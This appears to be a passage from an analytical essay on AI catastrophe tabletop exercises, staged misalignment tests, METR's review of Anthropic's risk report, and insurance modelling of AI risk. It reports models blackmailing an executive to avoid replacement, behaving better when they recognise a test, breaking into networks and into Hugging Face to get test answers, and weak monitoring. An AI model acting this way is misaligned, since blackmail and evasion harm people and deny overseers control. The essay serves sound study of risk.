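In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the players are senior officials who advise the US president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs over two months beginning in the spring of 2025. Each run takes two hours and has two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack has disrupted cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

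The four groups had 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts. Some runs are therefore better evidence than others of how a real cabinet would behave.

The main finding was that participants wanted very different responses depending on who had launched the attack, and some of these were incompatible. If China was responsible, they thought the United States should move quickly to deter it near Taiwan. If the attackers were rogue AI agents, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. This finding does not depend much on who played, because readers can follow the reasoning without having attended. It also gives officials a reason to prepare measures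 that would help in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

Players also believed the government lacked a good way to shut down selected machines without shutting down all of them. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, and they wanted backup systems and a private channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI. Officials can check such claims against existing plans. The number of gaps is less informative. The researchers set out to learn which capabilities and plans participants wished they had, and notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied, so almost any group would have produced a long list.

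All four groups wanted to counterattack the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics, but the scenario could not show which would work. Smith and colleagues suggest later runs in which players can identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those with the original runs would show whether these advantages help players use their time better, though the designers would still decide how well each capability worked.

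RAND's researchers chose to start with the crisis because they think American policy on AGI is more likely to develop in response to incidents than before them. They may be right, but starting there directs attention to the response. Some groups discussed what the government could have done to prevent the attack, but most of the published findings concern what it would need once the attack had begun.

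In another exercise, held in Washington in April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology asked participants to respond to uncertain reports that an AI laboratory had lost control of a system. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, who made a similar complaint afterwards, that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. He also thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered every threat. A search of government plans would test his first remark better than more exercises would, because the remark is about whether documents exist.

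### European cabinets and Canadian scenarios

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. Their government had publicly backed and funded an AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

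The second model removed the government's main source of influence. Ministers could press FlowGPT's developer to restrict access, but they could not recall copies of the other model from people's computers. The two turns helped show which measures depend on a cooperative developer and which, such as protecting hospitals and power stations, remain useful without one.

Participants spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem, because no one had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was and had to rely on its developer's account. National agencies lacked a basic assessment of how exposed important systems were to such attacks. Each government can find out whether it has these gaps by asking its own agencies.

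Shamir and colleagues also report that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis. This result is harder to interpret because the participants all played members of their own cabinet, so the slowness of foreign governments must have come from the script or from what the players expected. The exercises used real officials, so they are better evidence than RAND's mixed groups of how people in such jobs respond, but there was only one run per country. Even if all three groups had behaved identically and the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar governments that would do the same would be 29% to 100%.

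On March 26, 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. CIGI's 2026 report on the workshop, *AI National Security Scenarios* by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five situations that might exist in 2030. In the mildest, AI has stopped improving. In the second, it is more capable but still below human level, and society depends on it in fragile ways. The other three involve superintelligence controlled by several rivals, by one actor, or by nobody.

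Participants discussed these scenarios and the risks each would bring. The organizers had chosen the scenarios to draw attention to neglected dangers and had sent participants a background paper in advance, so the workshop could not show that the dangers were real. For instance, the fifth scenario threatens humanity's existence because its premise is that nobody can control the AI. Nobody has ruled out that possibility, but the scenario does not show that it could happen.

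Cass-Beggs and da Mota nevertheless make strong recommendations, including that no one should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. They justify their urgency by citing the pace of progress, the amount companies are investing and the opinions of scientists. That evidence is the right basis for judging the recommendations, because a discussion of a scenario among 30 people is not evidence that the scenario is likely.

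### Companies rehearse the aftermath

AI companies also hold exercises. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios on October 9, Curi (2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately playing out the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event. They expected the event to be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI responded that it works through a range of scenarios that "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

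A company that rehearses the political reaction can learn whether it has agreed on a spokesperson, how quickly it could tell the government which model was involved, and what it would say to a demand to turn its systems off. It doesn't learn whether its engineers would notice the attack or could stop it, because the exercise begins after they have failed. OpenAI's statement could also cover exercises about the accident itself, but those would need different players and test different plans.

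The public might benefit from some of this preparation. A hurried Congress might welcome well-thought-out proposals, as Parliament welcomed the draft influenza bill in 2020. The companies also have an obvious interest in what those proposals contain.

Executives are poorly placed to predict how Congress would behave. According to Curi, the planners assumed that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI, but that the economy's dependence on AI investment and the number of models already available to download would make this difficult. These assumptions may be reasonable, but a game that starts from them can't confirm them. Companies would learn more by watching real politicians play. DiMolfetta reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) that some House members took part in an exercise about AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis.

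Many industry insiders also told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Others can score this forecast by October 2027, and it needs support from outside the exercises. Insiders know about incidents that the public doesn't, so their opinion deserves some weight, but rehearsing the aftermath may have raised their estimates.

### Who plays the AI

Kesten Green's students could predict the decisions of Iraqi officials partly because the roles they played had clear interests. Nobody knows as much about what an AI system that has escaped human control would want, so organizers have had to fill that gap in other ways. The table shows what they did and the strongest claim each exercise can support.

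| Exercise | How organizers set the AI's behavior | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | A die roll usually decides whether the final system is safe | People like these players tend to respond in certain ways |
| AI Futures Project | A person plays the AI, and dice choose its values | A sequence is possible if the AI's assumed abilities are |
| Robot Insurgency | The script describes silent agents with unknown motives | The government's plans have certain gaps |
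| European exercises | The script has criminals use the AI as a tool | The governments' plans have certain gaps |
| Canadian workshop | Each scenario states whether people can control the AI | Nobody has yet ruled a sequence out |
| Company exercises | The catastrophe has already happened | The company's plan for the aftermath has certain gaps |

None of them supports a claim about how often governments would respond in a particular way, or about how likely a catastrophe is.

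A scripted AI gives every group the same problem, which makes the groups easier to compare, but it can't react to what they do. RAND's players asked for an analysis of the rogue agents' psychology, but none existed because the designers had not given the agents any motives. The players also made plans for dealing with the agents, but the agents never resisted.

A human player can react, but may not react as an AI would. Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably worse than a real one's, which would make the exercise understate the danger. The exercise could also overstate it, since a person told to play a rogue AI is likely to pursue power with a single coherent plan. In Anthropic's 2026 break-ins, the models stuck to their assigned exercise and did not try to hide, which few people would think to do when playing a dangerous AI.

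If dice determine the AI's values, nobody has to guess them in any one game, but the designers still choose the odds. Suppose they give the AI a 50% chance of being hostile, and the humans lose 80% of games against a hostile AI and 10% of the others. The humans will lose 45% of all games. If the designers lower the chance of hostility to 10%, the humans will lose only 17%, even though everyone plays the same way. A tally of endings would therefore mean little without the odds the designers chose. The separate loss rates of 80% and 10% would be more informative, if the person playing the AI were a good substitute for a real one.

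Organizers could have a real AI model play the rogue superintelligence, as Kenneth Payne had models play national leaders in *AI Arms and Influence*. But a model asked to play that role probably draws on the many stories about rogue AI in its training data. Researchers use staged tests to learn how a model behaves when it hasn't been told to play a villain.

### How a staged test works

One of the best-known staged tests is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. They gave 16 models from several developers a business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. In the company's email, each model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to blackmail him to prevent the replacement.

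The researchers ran each model through the situation 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models almost never did so in a version with no threat of replacement and no conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. This is good evidence that the threat and the conflict caused the blackmail.

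Staged tests have an advantage over exercises because researchers can run them many times. When a behavior appears in 96 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 90% to 99%, whereas a single exercise that ends in failure is compatible with almost any failure rate. The real system also makes the choices in a staged test, so researchers don't need to guess what it would do. A staged test can therefore support a claim about how the system's responses are distributed, which none of the exercises could.

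However, that claim applies to one invented situation, which Lynch and colleagues acknowledge was contrived. The scenario placed the evidence of the affair directly in front of the model and left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the model may have responded to an obvious cue in a story. Running the scenario 10,000 times would narrow the confidence interval without making the situation more realistic. The researchers also knew of no case in which a model had behaved like this in real use.

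Testing models in many situations helps. For example, researchers might give AI agents tasks in 25 invented scenarios and find that one model cheats in 4% of runs and another in 60%.

If models differed that much, it would be hard to defend an exercise in which "the AI" behaves in one typical way. An exercise about agents that cheat would be realistic for the model with the 60% rate but far-fetched for the other.

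An average can still hide differences between scenarios that a developer needs to know about. If every scenario had the same number of runs, the 4% rate could mean that the model cheats occasionally in all 25 scenarios, or always in one and never in the others. In the second case, the developer would have a specific fault to look for, and a customer whose work resembled that one scenario should expect the model to cheat constantly.

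### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it works out that its situation is not real. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

If this reflects a general tendency, staged tests understate the danger, and the error grows as models get better at recognizing them. Suppose a model with those two rates recognizes 80% of tests. Researchers would measure blackmail in 0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1%, or about 16% of runs. In real use, the rate in the same circumstances would be 55% if the model always believed the situation was real. However, the gap between 6.5% and 55.1% does not isolate the effect of that belief, because the model sorted the runs itself. Whatever led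 it to think a run was real might also have made blackmail more attractive.

Anthropic's recreation of its most worrying break-in may instead have overstated the danger, because the newer models did harm only after recognizing the simulation and might have behaved better on a network they knew to be real. But Claude Mythos 5 caused the original incident while believing that the real internet was a simulation, so a model that believes it is in a simulation can still do real harm.

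Researchers therefore can't correct for models recognizing tests by adjusting every result by the same amount. They can build tests from records of real work, which gives models fewer signs that a situation is artificial, and compare the results with the same models' behavior in ordinary use. If the two agree for common kinds of misbehavior, researchers have some reason to trust the tests on rare kinds, though a model may well be more careful when more is at stake.

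### From a test to the world

Even if a model never recognized a test, how often it misbehaved in real use would depend on how often the tested situation arose, as well as on the rate the test measured. Suppose people give AI agents a billion tasks a day, and one task in ten million puts an agent in a position like the one in the blackmail test. At a 96% rate, there would be 96 cases of blackmail a day. If only one task in ten billion did so, there would be about one case every ten days. The test estimates the 96% rate to within a few percentage points, but an estimate of how often the situation arises could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

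Like an exercise, a staged test thus supports a claim about what would happen if a situation arose, but not about how often it will arise. AI developers can estimate that frequency in a way nuclear planners never could, because AI agents are already in use and leave records. Anthropic, for example, searched 481 million transcripts for incidents like its break-ins. This method works for situations that current models already meet, but it can't show how often a more capable future model will have the chance to do something that no present model could attempt.

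If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 runs of a staged test, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful behavior in that situation is about 0.3%. At that rate, the model could still take about 3,000 harmful actions if the situation arose a million times in real use. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, researchers would need about three million runs without harmful behavior, and even those would cover only the situations they had thought to stage.

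METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how much reassurance such evidence can give. Its review, published on October 20, 2026, assessed Anthropic's July judgment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models to behave. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

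METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This criticism is serious because a finding of low risk is informative only if the same methods would probably have produced a different result for a dangerous model. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the methods would find low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, a finding of low risk should reduce the outsider's estimate only to about 16%. If they would miss a high risk only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 3%. Nobody has measured these rates for Anthropic's methods, and measuring them would require models that researchers already knew to be dangerous.

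The review also showed that outsiders can overrate a company's monitoring when they see only its public report. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For now, METR agrees with Anthropic mostly because of what the models can't do. That is a good reason to expect no catastrophe, because a model that can't carry out a disastrous plan is safe even if it is inclined to try. Developers will lose that reason as models become more capable, and will then have to rely on their safeguards and on evidence about how the models are inclined to behave, which METR found much less convincing.

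## Putting probabilities and losses on imagined events

METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models in words, but an insurer has to quantify a risk before selling a policy against it. For hurricanes and earthquakes, insurers do this with catastrophe models, which combine historical records with simulated disasters. Terrorism has too short a record for this method and AI catastrophe has none, so anyone calculating an expected loss has to estimate the frequency some other way.

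### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model has four parts: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and loss. In a hurricane model, the hazard is a catalog of simulated storms. Modelers use past storms to estimate how often hurricanes reach each stretch of coast, how strong they are and how they move, and then simulate thousands of years of storms with the same properties. Exposure is an inventory of the insured buildings, with their locations, construction and value. Vulnerability is the share of a building's value that wind of a given speed destroys. The loss part converts the damage into payments under the insurer's policies. Earthquake models work the same way, with ground shaking in place of wind.

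Suppose a simulated storm brings winds of 120 miles an hour to a wooden house worth $300,000. If such winds destroy 20% of the value of similar houses on average, the damage is $60,000, and after a $6,000 deductible the insurer pays $54,000. The computer repeats this for every building and every storm. If the payments over 10,000 simulated years add up to $2 trillion, the average annual loss is $200 million, which premiums have to cover before expenses and profit. The modeler also ranks the years by loss. In any one year, the insurer has a 1% chance of losing at least as much as in the 100th worst of the 10,000 years, and this figure helps it decide how much capital and reinsurance (insurance for insurers) it needs.

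American civil defense planners made a similar calculation in the 1950s, using city maps marked with circles of blast damage. They assumed the bomb would fall, whereas a hurricane model also includes an estimate of how often the storm will come.

Karen Clark built the first such model and founded Applied Insurance Research to sell it. Until then, according to Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017), insurers typically managed their business by the premiums they collected and gave reinsurers no data on what they had insured. An insurer could therefore collect modest premiums on more coastal houses than it could afford to rebuild.

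Hurricane Andrew changed this in August 1992. In Intelligent Insurer's *Karen Clark interview the vital development of cat risk models*, Clark recalls that four hours after landfall, her company faxed clients a warning that losses could exceed $13 billion. Even the underwriters who used the model didn't believe it. Nine months later, the industry realized it would pay about $15 billion, and rating agencies began asking insurers for model results. In November 1992, Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, objected to treating Andrew as a freak storm and argued that the damage should not have surprised insurers.

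According to Milliman's *What is a catastrophe model?*, 11 insurers became insolvent after Hurricane Andrew but none after Katrina in 2005, by which time the industry had adopted the models. The models probably helped, but insurers had also stopped covering some of their riskiest customers. Collier and Cox (2021) report in *Governing urban resilience* that companies dropped more than 80,000 Florida policyholders after the hurricanes of the early 1990s, and that a state-backed insurer of last resort held nearly a million policies by September 1996. Much of Katrina's damage also came from flooding, which a federal program covers.

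Clark's fax estimated the losses from a storm that had already arrived, so it tested only part of the model. The payments matched the estimate fairly well, but they could not show how often such storms come. Modelers estimate that frequency from more than a century of hurricane records, just as earthquake modelers use instrument readings and traces of older earthquakes in the ground. Vulnerability estimates also draw on insurance claims from earlier storms. A simulated hurricane may be worse than any real one, but modelers assemble it from parts they have observed many times.

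Ulrich Beck, the theorist of the risk society, argued that private insurance reaches its limit at catastrophes. As Collier and Cox note, insurers have since extended coverage to many catastrophes, partly because of these models, and Beck later revised his view, calling such coverage "selective" and "fragile". Hurricanes are a favorable case, however, because storms do not pick targets or adapt when a city improves its defenses.

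### A car bomb in Atlanta

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers about $45 billion. Afterwards, according to a committee report of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), insurers recognized that they lacked the data to model or price terrorism reliably, and many raised premiums steeply or excluded terrorism from their policies. In response, Congress passed a law in 2002 under which the government shares the losses. After an attack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the year before. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses beyond that, within an overall limit of $100 billion a year.

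The Treasury sends insurers an invented attack scenario every year to find out what an attack might cost. In the scenario for its 2024 request, a car bomb explodes at a street corner in downtown Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023. It contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of cesium-137, a radioactive metal. The blast spreads the cesium over 200 meters, and a light wind carries it about 10 kilometers to the northeast. The Treasury asked insurers to estimate the property damage, the business their customers would lose, and the medical costs of everyone at work in the area.

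The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) contains the answers. Larger American insurers expected to lose $3.6 billion, certain foreign insurers $0.7 billion, and captives, which companies set up to insure themselves, $5.8 billion. The total of about $10.1 billion leaves out small insurers. It also leaves out liability claims, which made up about 12% of losses after September 11. The Treasury would pay $4.5 billion of the total and later recover it through surcharges on commercial policies.

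The Treasury did not ask how likely the bombing was, so nobody can calculate an expected loss from the answers. The expected loss would be $101 million a year if such an attack happened once every 100 years, but $1 million a year if it happened once every 10,000 years. Officials also need frequencies to rank the scenarios by importance. Insurers estimated losses of $1.5 billion for a 2025 scenario in Newark and $14.6 billion for a 2026 scenario in Ashburn, Virginia. Yet attacks like the one in Newark would cost more per year on average if they happened once every 50 years and attacks like the one in Ashburn happened once every 1,000.

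The loss estimates are uncertain too. Using a commercial model, the Federal Insurance Office estimated that saboteurs who released radiation from a nuclear plant near New York could cause $240.8 billion in damage to other people's property. That is about three times the inflation-adjusted figures in 1957 and 1975 government studies of reactor accidents. No attack on a nuclear plant has caused a major release, so, unlike after Hurricane Andrew, there are no payments to compare with any of these figures.

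Some models of cyberattacks do include frequencies. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) includes a simulation of a self-spreading program that encrypts computers running a common operating system and demands a ransom. Across 61 insurers, the average annual loss was $239 million. Losses would reach $3.3 billion about once in 100 years and $49 billion about once in 1,000. The WannaCry worm of 2017 was similar and hit about 300,000 computers, but it cost insurers only about $60 million. Networked computers have existed for only a few decades, so the one-in-1,000-year figure comes mostly from the modelers' assumptions.

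### The Dark Speculation proposal

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose extending the Treasury's exercise to AI and adding the missing frequencies. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". An unimagined catastrophe becomes an imagined one when somebody describes it, and an observed one if it happens. The aim is to describe as many catastrophes as possible before they happen, partly to avoid the Lucretius problem of mistaking the worst past event for the worst possible one.

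An agency, which could be a public body, a nonprofit or an insurance firm, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. The story sets out who acts, including any AI systems, what they do and in what order. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist gets an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars. The agency sends the story to a separate group of underwriters, who judge risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and what it would cost. The agency combines their answers with estimates for past events, publishes the result and writes another story.

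A useful story also includes a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway example, the AI developer could have detected the request and alerted the authorities, who could then have checked laboratories or warned passengers. A story can therefore suggest a precaution even if the underwriters' estimates are poor.

The mathematics comes from insurance. Carpenter and colleagues assume that catastrophes of each type arrive at random at a constant average rate, regardless of past events, and that each causes a loss of random size. If λ is the average number of events a year and ξ is the average loss per event, the expected annual loss is λ × ξ. Analysts calculate both numbers from the record for observed events, and the underwriters supply them for imagined ones. The proposed estimate sums λ × ξ over all observed and imagined events. Carpenter and colleagues leave out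 unimagined events, which nobody can estimate, and deliberately set aside slow, everyday harms.

Suppose the record contains five AI incidents in 20 years, with an average loss of $0.4 billion, and the agency has written two stories, one about an attack on the power grid and one about an epidemic.

| Event | Frequency per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed incidents | 0.25 | $0.4 billion | $0.1 billion |
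| Imagined grid attack | 0.01 | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Imagined epidemic | 0.002 | $400 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Total | | | $1.4 billion |

An analyst who used only the record would report $0.1 billion. Carpenter and colleagues assume instead that the analyst informally accounts for part of the imagined risk. If that part is a fifth, the analyst reports 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.3, or $0.36 billion, which is $1.04 billion too low if the underwriters are right. The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. If each event always caused its average loss, the standard deviation of yearly losses would be about $19 billion, nearly all of it due to the epidemic. The analyst would put it at about $8 billion. This variation matters to an insurer because it has to survive the bad years as well as break even on average.

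### Whether the new estimate is nearer the truth

The paper's main theorem states that an analyst who doesn't speculate has a bias of (π − 1) × λ × ξ for each imagined risk, where π is the share of the risk that the analyst notices. The bias is negative whenever π is less than 1, so the analyst appears to underestimate the danger. But Carpenter and colleagues measure the bias against their own estimate, which already includes the underwriters' figures for imagined events, so the theorem shows only that leaving out positive numbers makes a sum smaller. Whether the larger sum is closer to the real risk depends on how accurate the underwriters' figures are.

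Suppose the true figures are those in the table, but the underwriters overstate the frequency of the epidemic tenfold, at 2% a year. Their estimate is then 0.1 + 0.5 + 8, or $8.6 billion, instead of the true $1.4 billion. An analyst who counted only a fifth of the imagined risk, including the exaggeration, would report $1.8 billion. By the paper's measure, this analyst is $6.8 billion too low, although the reported figure is only $0.4 billion above the true one. In this example, the analyst is closer to the truth than the underwriters if they overstate the epidemic's frequency by just over a factor of two. Errors of that size are plausible, since AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on the chance of human extinction by AI.

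Carpenter and colleagues first assume that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average zero and are unrelated to the size of the true loss. Under that assumption, speculation makes the average estimate less precise but does not bias it.

This is too optimistic about estimates of very rare events, because a frequency can't fall below zero. If an event's true chance is one in a million, an underwriter's estimate can be too low by at most one in a million, but it can easily be too high by a hundred times that. Suppose the agency writes 100 stories about such events, each with a loss of $400 billion, and the underwriters give each one a chance of one in 10,000 a year. Together they add $4 billion to the expected loss, when the correct addition is $0.04 billion. Each estimate looks small, but the total grows with every story. Biased speculation can therefore be worse than no speculation,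 although Carpenter and colleagues write that it is better than none if it keeps generating new scenarios.

The detail in the stories causes another difficulty. The chance that a bomb will explode at one particular corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a given day is practically zero. To give a useful frequency, the underwriters need to know which class of events the story represents, such as radioactive bombs in American cities. If one story stands for radioactive bombs and another for attacks on Atlanta, adding their expected losses counts radioactive bombs in Atlanta twice. The authors recognize that categories must not overlap, but they do not say how much of a story's detail an underwriter needs.

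Still, leaving an imagined event out of the sum gives it a frequency of zero, which is too low for anything that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues suggest running the process to see whether it is useful. Within a few years, that could show whether the stories lead to worthwhile precautions, but it would take far longer to show whether the frequencies were right.

### Anxious writers and calm underwriters

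The paper later considers what happens if people overestimate a catastrophe so badly that a regulator bans or delays AI without good reason. It uses the term "red line event" for an event whose expected loss is high enough to trigger such a response.

If the writers and underwriters are overanxious, the process can produce a false alarm that a less attentive analyst would have avoided. The paper accepts this and adds that false alarms are more likely in the early rounds, when a single estimate has more weight. Suppose underwriters judge the epidemic twice and give it 2% once and 0.2% once. The average is 1.1%, and the expected loss is $4.4 billion a year. If they judge it ten times and give 2% once and 0.2% the other nine times, the average is 0.38% and the expected loss is $1.5 billion a year. But repetition doesn't help if all the underwriters share the same fear.

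In the paper's more hopeful case, anxious writers produce a story about the deaths of millions, and calm underwriters examine it and give it a frequency close to zero. The paper argues that separating the two jobs allows the underwriters to be skeptical.

Writers have to make a story detailed and convincing, and weeks of imagining an event may make it seem more likely to them, as a day of acting it out can for players in an exercise. This is a good reason to leave the estimates to underwriters who had no part in the writing. They have no story to defend, but reading it closely enough to estimate the loss could affect them in the same way. An agency could reduce this effect by having one group estimate the frequency from a short, plain description of the class of events, and giving the full story only to those who estimate the loss.

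The mathematical result for calm underwriters assumes that their errors in estimating frequency shrink as the imagined catastrophe grows. The paper does not derive this assumption, and the reverse seems at least as plausible, because underwriters learn from claims and see fewer claims for larger disasters. They may be very good at estimating the cost of a contaminated office district but no better than other educated people at estimating how often an AI system will help someone contaminate one.

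The Treasury's exercise can't settle the matter because the insurers, though separate from the scenario writers, estimate only losses. An insurer that finds a scenario absurd has no way to give it a low probability. The exercise is therefore a precedent for only half of the proposal, and it leaves out the harder half, which is estimating probabilities.

Carpenter and colleagues list further limits. Real attacks may come in clusters, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness in widely used software, but their model assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely. Damage to the power grid could spread to finance and transport. Criminals might learn from the stories, and a misaligned AI system might avoid the harms that people had prepared for and choose one they had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some of the stories private, although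 in their basic procedure the agency publishes every story.

### Insuring AI losses

That August, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) argued for an AI version of the Treasury's exercise. They point out that the existing exercise is mandatory for most of the relevant insurers, gets answers from at least 90% of them, and belongs to a program that costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. An AI catastrophe might be much larger than a car bomb, but one that took the form of an epidemic or a blackout would cause kinds of damage that insurers already know how to estimate. They also note that people considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, but a thriving industry now insures against it.

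That industry depends on the government's promise to share the worst losses, and too few attacks have produced large claims for anyone to know whether its prices are right. The essay also argues that underwriting would restrain exaggerated fears of AI by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. Underwriting would do so only if the new exercise required probability estimates, which the Treasury's exercise does not require.

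The 2026 scenario comes close to an AI catastrophe in its effects. Terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centers in Ashburn while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. About $12.9 billion of the estimated $14.6 billion in losses comes from the cyberattack. Moody's, a risk analysis company, is developing a tool to help insurers answer such requests.

Insurers already carry some AI risk through their cyber policies, since malicious software can do the same damage whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. The Federal Insurance Office collected data from 147 insurers that had taken in $4.79 billion in cyber premiums and promised up to $1.94 trillion in coverage, or about $400 for every dollar of premium. Some insurers are trying to exclude AI risks from other kinds of policy. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from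 Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. A few companies sell AI coverage deliberately. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered policies that cover ordinary commercial failures rather than catastrophes, paying when an AI system performs worse than its developer promised.

Insurers have reason to be wary even when the chance of a single failure is known, because many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss caused by AI. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the actual cost will usually be within about $20 million of that. If all the companies use one model that fails either for all of them or for none, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion.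 The expected cost is the same, but the shared failure could bankrupt an insurer that could easily afford the independent ones.

The government's terrorism program might not cover a disaster caused by an AI system pursuing some task of its own, because the program covers acts by people who are trying to coerce the public or influence the government. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were trying to get the answers to a test.

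Others suggest catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme losses to investors. The investors receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. After Hurricane Sandy, New York's transit authority issued one that would pay out if the storm surge reached a set height at certain monitoring points. Collier and Cox found that investors bought it because they trusted the catastrophe model behind the price. An AI bond would need an equally clear trigger, perhaps the number of hours that a major cloud provider was out of service. Investors would also have to believe an estimate of how often that trigger would be met, and they would have no record comparable to that of past storm surges to check it against.

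## Whether exercises can justify spending on safety

An investor in a catastrophe bond needs an estimate of how often the disaster will happen. A government deciding whether to pay for a precaution sometimes needs less information, because it only has to judge whether the disaster is likely enough to justify the price. An exercise can help officials calculate the minimum probability that would justify it, but can't show whether the real probability is above or below that minimum.

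### From a gap to a budget request

Suppose players in a simulated cyberattack discover that a group of hospitals keeps its backup files on the same network as the original files, so an attacker could destroy both at once. The organizers then ask the government to pay for separate backups. Their request depends on four premises, and the exercise supports some of them much better than others.

| Premise | What the exercise contributes | Better evidence |
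|---|---|---|
| The hospitals have this gap | Good evidence | An inspection of the hospitals |
| Closing it would reduce the harm if an attack came | Some evidence | Technical tests and experience from real attacks |
| An attack is likely enough | Almost nothing | Records of attacks and precursors, or expert judgment |
| The money would not do more good elsewhere | Almost nothing | The costs and benefits of other measures |

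Organizers could run the exercise again with separate backups to see whether they would help. Players might then spend the afternoon reopening wards instead of moving patients. But an adjudicator would decide how fast the backups worked, so a timed test on real hospital computers would be better evidence.

Officials can also leave out the probability without noticing. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), by the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart, describes how the US Department of Homeland Security often scored possible terrorist targets. The department gave each target as many as 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and as many as 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added them. A target with 70 points for vulnerability and consequences and 0 for likelihood would outrank one with 40 and 20. Multiplying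 the scores would have put the first target last. Organizers make the same mistake if they rank gaps only by how much damage each one caused in the exercise.

Exercises provide even less evidence about other uses of the money. Players can explain which of two precautions they would have preferred during the attack, but they have not played through a flood or epidemic that the same money could have prepared for.

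### Break-even analysis

Officials who can't estimate the probability of a disaster can still calculate how high it would have to be to justify a precaution. The precaution's expected yearly benefit is p × r × L, where p is the yearly probability of the disaster, L is the loss it would cause, and r is the share of that loss the precaution would prevent. The precaution breaks even when this benefit equals its yearly cost, C, which happens when p = C/(r × L).

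A measure that costs $200 million a year and would remove 10% of a $100 billion loss saves $10 billion if the disaster happens. It breaks even if the disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year ($200 million / $10 billion). If the loss would be $1 trillion, it breaks even at 0.2%.

An exercise can inform estimates of r and perhaps L, but not p. If one showed that the hospitals had separate backups but nobody on the night shift knew how to use them, officials might lower r from 10% to 1%, which would raise the break-even probability from 2% to 20%. An exercise can therefore weaken the case for spending as well as strengthen it.

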